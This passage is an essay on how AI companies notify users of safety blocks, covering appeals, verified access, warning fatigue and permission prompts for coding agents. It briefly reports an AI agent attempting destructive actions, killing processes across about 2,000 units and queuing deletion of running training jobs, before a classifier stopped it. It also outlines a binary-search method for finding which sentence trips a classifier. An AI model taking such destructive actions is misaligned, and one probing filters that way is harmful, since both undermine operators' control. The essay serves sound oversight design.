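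Even where the duty applies, the notice may not be useful. Online platforms also file their statements of reasons in a public database, and studies cited in *Record Sufficiency* found large differences in what platforms submit.

### Choices in designing a notice

Telling users about an intervention lets them challenge it and keeps them from unknowingly relying on a weakened answer, but it also helps people probe the filter. Evidence from social platforms favors disclosure, though not conclusively. The evidence on chatbots is more limited and includes the backlash that made Anthropic reveal its hidden restriction on Fable 5.

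A company can also discourage probing without hiding the notice. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any output. It charges only for blocks in biology, distillation and frontier model development, where it reports its lowest false positive rates. Even at Fable 5's output price of $50 per million tokens, a 500-token question would cost 2.5 cents, and 10,000 of them would cost $250. That might bother a hobbyist running an automated attack, but it would hardly bother a well-funded group, and people whose harmless questions are blocked pay it too.

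A notice that points to the offending words would help an honest user most, but it would also help an attacker. Suppose a document has 64 sentences and one of them, by itself, triggers the classifier. An attacker who sees only that a block occurred can find that sentence in six attempts (2⁶ = 64) by sending half the document, keeping whichever half triggers the block, and repeating. An honest user who gets the same notice may give up. The attacker needs more attempts if the classifier reacts to a combination of sentences, and the attempts become riskier if the company restricts accounts after repeated flags.

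Naming the category is a reasonable compromise because honest users learn whether to check their chemistry notes or their code, while attackers learn little they couldn't guess. The Reddit survey supports giving reasons, though in the laboratory reasons helped little once refusals became frequent.

A notice that makes a vague accusation may be worse than one that gives no reason. In the OpenAI forum post *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, horiyuko157 reported using Codex only for ordinary web pages. The email didn't identify the activity that had triggered the warning. The reply to the post suggested that an HTML editor the user had built might have resembled misuse. It linked to an appeal form but cautioned that even a review might not reveal the details. This is one user's unverified account, but if it is accurate, the user couldn't know what to avoid next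 time.

There is less evidence on whether a notice should identify what blocked the response. OpenAI's June messages don't. Anthropic distinguishes blocks by a classifier from refusals by the model, at least in its documentation for developers. Identifying an automated check tells users that a machine may have made a mistake, which is useful if they want to appeal. It could also reduce trust in borderline cases, as it did in one moderation experiment, and users of companion chatbots might see the check as a censor. No experiment has settled how chatbot users react. Until there is better evidence, it seems best to identify the source accurately, because a user who blames the model for a classifier's mistake will report the wrong problem.

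Checking an answer before showing it makes users wait, but showing it sooner risks having to retract it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company may hold back an answer while it runs more checks, and show nothing if the answer fails. This avoids erasing text the user has already read. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the delay, but a spinner alone doesn't tell users why they are waiting. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers how to deal with blocks that can still come partway through an answer. The customer pays for the text produced before the block.

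A notice could appear even earlier, like the warnings Reddit users saw before posting. For example, an app might check an attachment when the user adds it and flag a problem before they write a question. There is strong evidence that the Reddit warnings reduce post removals, but applying it to chatbots is speculative, partly because a Reddit user can add a missing question mark, while a student who needs to ask about viruses can't avoid the topic.

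### Appeals and verified access

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives some idea of how often appeals succeed. Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

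These figures show that appeals correct errors on a large scale, but the 30 percent figure can't be applied to all removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. Under Article 20, online platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and can't leave decisions on them entirely to automation.

Chatbot users have less to rely on when they want to challenge a safety intervention. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services it covers and mentions a right to challenge "certain moderation decisions," but doesn't specify whether these include refusals. Users can send feedback with the thumbs-down button, but this doesn't lift account-level checks. Those who get repeated false positives can contact support, and OpenAI asks them for details including the exact message, the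 model, the time and the request ID. A button in the notice that sends all these details would make complaining much easier.

The remedies also depend on the kind of restriction. When OpenAI limits a developer's access to its security models, the limit lasts seven days, and the developer can ask support to lift it sooner. Developers can also attach an identifier to each of their users, and OpenAI blocks that identifier from its models if it is highly confident that the user has violated its policies. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier," so an appeal can't do much for a user blocked by mistake.

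Even a good appeal process is too slow for most single refusals. Someone with homework due tonight needs an answer now, so a fallback helps more than an appeal. Appeals make more sense for restrictions that last or recur.

Verified access is like an appeal granted in advance. It can spare a security professional dozens of false positives, but users must give up some privacy, and it favors those with an established employer. OpenAI's biology program, for example, accepts only eligible researchers at approved organizations, which excludes most students and amateurs. Verification also can't prevent an approved person from misusing the access. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published a comparison of misuse with and without verification, so the argument for it is mainly that text alone doesn't reveal intent.

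### Repeated warnings and permission prompts

A notice works only if people read it. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analyzed more than 25 million browser security warnings in *Alice in Warningland*. Chrome users clicked through 70 percent of warnings about untrusted encrypted connections, but fewer than a quarter of those about malware or phishing. So whether people heed a warning depends partly on its design and its subject.

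In a 2015 brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that the brain's visual response to a security warning fell sharply the second time people saw it. Warnings that varied in appearance held attention better.

General warnings on chatbots don't seem to work well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI answers that may be wrong. A standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning made no significant difference to whether medical students took the chatbot's diagnostic advice. More specific information looked more promising. In one study, describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

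The review concerns false answers, not safety interventions, and most of its studies measured only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they became suspicious or checked it. Still, it is a reason for companies not to attach the same safety message to every answer. If most notices are irrelevant, users may also miss a notice that a weaker model has answered.

The problem becomes more serious when people supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and changing files. Claude Code used to ask for permission before most such actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove users were careless, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were safe.

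Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. "Auto mode," in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

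| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

People caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both the classifier and a person to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A human who approves each action may therefore add much less safety than the display suggests.

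Attention also declined over time. Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The article also doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain a gap between 14 and 89 percent.

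Anthropic reports that, outside the experiment, 62 percent of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users were circumventing a safety intervention meant to protect their own computers. Annoyance at repeated interruptions is enough to explain this without invoking reactance.

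Supervisors should probably face fewer, more important decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. This may show that people pay more attention to plans, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach.

A sensible system would use a classifier for routine commands, and ask a person about the overall plan and actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For agents that do security work, OpenAI advises developers to pause ambiguous or high-risk actions for human approval, and to block actions if nobody is available to review them.

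When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. This saves the user an interruption, but a supervisor should still be able to see what the agent tried to do. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude attempted to kill processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The classifier stopped these actions, but someone deciding whether to give the agent more freedom would want to know about them. A short list of blocked actions at the end of a task could show this without asking for dozens of approvals.

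Auto mode returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The display should explain why the prompts have come back, because a user who hasn't seen one for hours could mistake them for routine requests. An organization could test whether its supervisors are paying attention by occasionally showing them a harmless prompt that looks dangerous, as Anthropic's experiment did.

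### A biology student's question

Suppose a student preparing for an exam asks a chatbot why influenza changes faster than measles. This is a textbook question, but a classifier flags it because it concerns viruses. The company could show a bare notice:

> This request was blocked.

It could explain the block:

> An automated safety check blocked this question because it concerns viruses. The check sometimes blocks harmless questions. This block doesn't affect your account.

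Or it could add a fallback and an appeal:

> An automated safety check flagged this question because it concerns viruses, so a less capable model answered it. This doesn't affect your account, and your next question will go to the original model. If you think the check was wrong, you can select "Report a mistake" and a person will review it within three days.

Each notice gives different information to the student and to someone who wants help making a virus more dangerous:

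| Notice | What the student learns | What the hostile user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | The request failed, but not whether the topic, the wording or an attachment was the problem | The request triggered a block, which is enough to start probing |
| Explained | The topic triggered a fallible check, and there is no penalty | Which filter triggered, which the topic had probably given away |
| Fallback and appeal | The same, plus an answer and a way to report the mistake | The same, plus what the weaker model will answer and how to reach a human reviewer |

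The hostile user can already learn most of what would help them from the bare notice, so the explanation gives them little more. It helps the student a lot, because without it they might reword the question several times or assume that the chatbot doesn't know the answer. If an attachment were the cause, the notice should name the file.

The fallback doesn't give the hostile user much either, provided the weaker model has its own safeguards and the company already lets anyone use it. It probably helps the student more than any wording of the notice would, since a weaker model can explain why influenza changes quickly. The appeal carries more risk, because a hostile user could invent a university course to persuade the reviewer. Letting the reviewer correct the classifier's mistake without unlocking restricted answers would limit that risk.

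The notice also has to be true. OpenAI couldn't promise that a flag has no effect on the account, because repeated flags can lead to checks on every request. Anthropic couldn't promise that the next question will go to the original model unless it changed how its apps handle a fallback.

Promising human review could be expensive. If the company flags 10,000 questions a day, users appeal 5 percent of the flags and each review takes three minutes, the company would need 25 hours of reviewing a day, or three to four full-time employees. At a million flags a day, it would need more than 300. A company that can't afford this could review a sample of users' reports to improve the classifier, but it should call the button "Send feedback" and not promise an individual decision.
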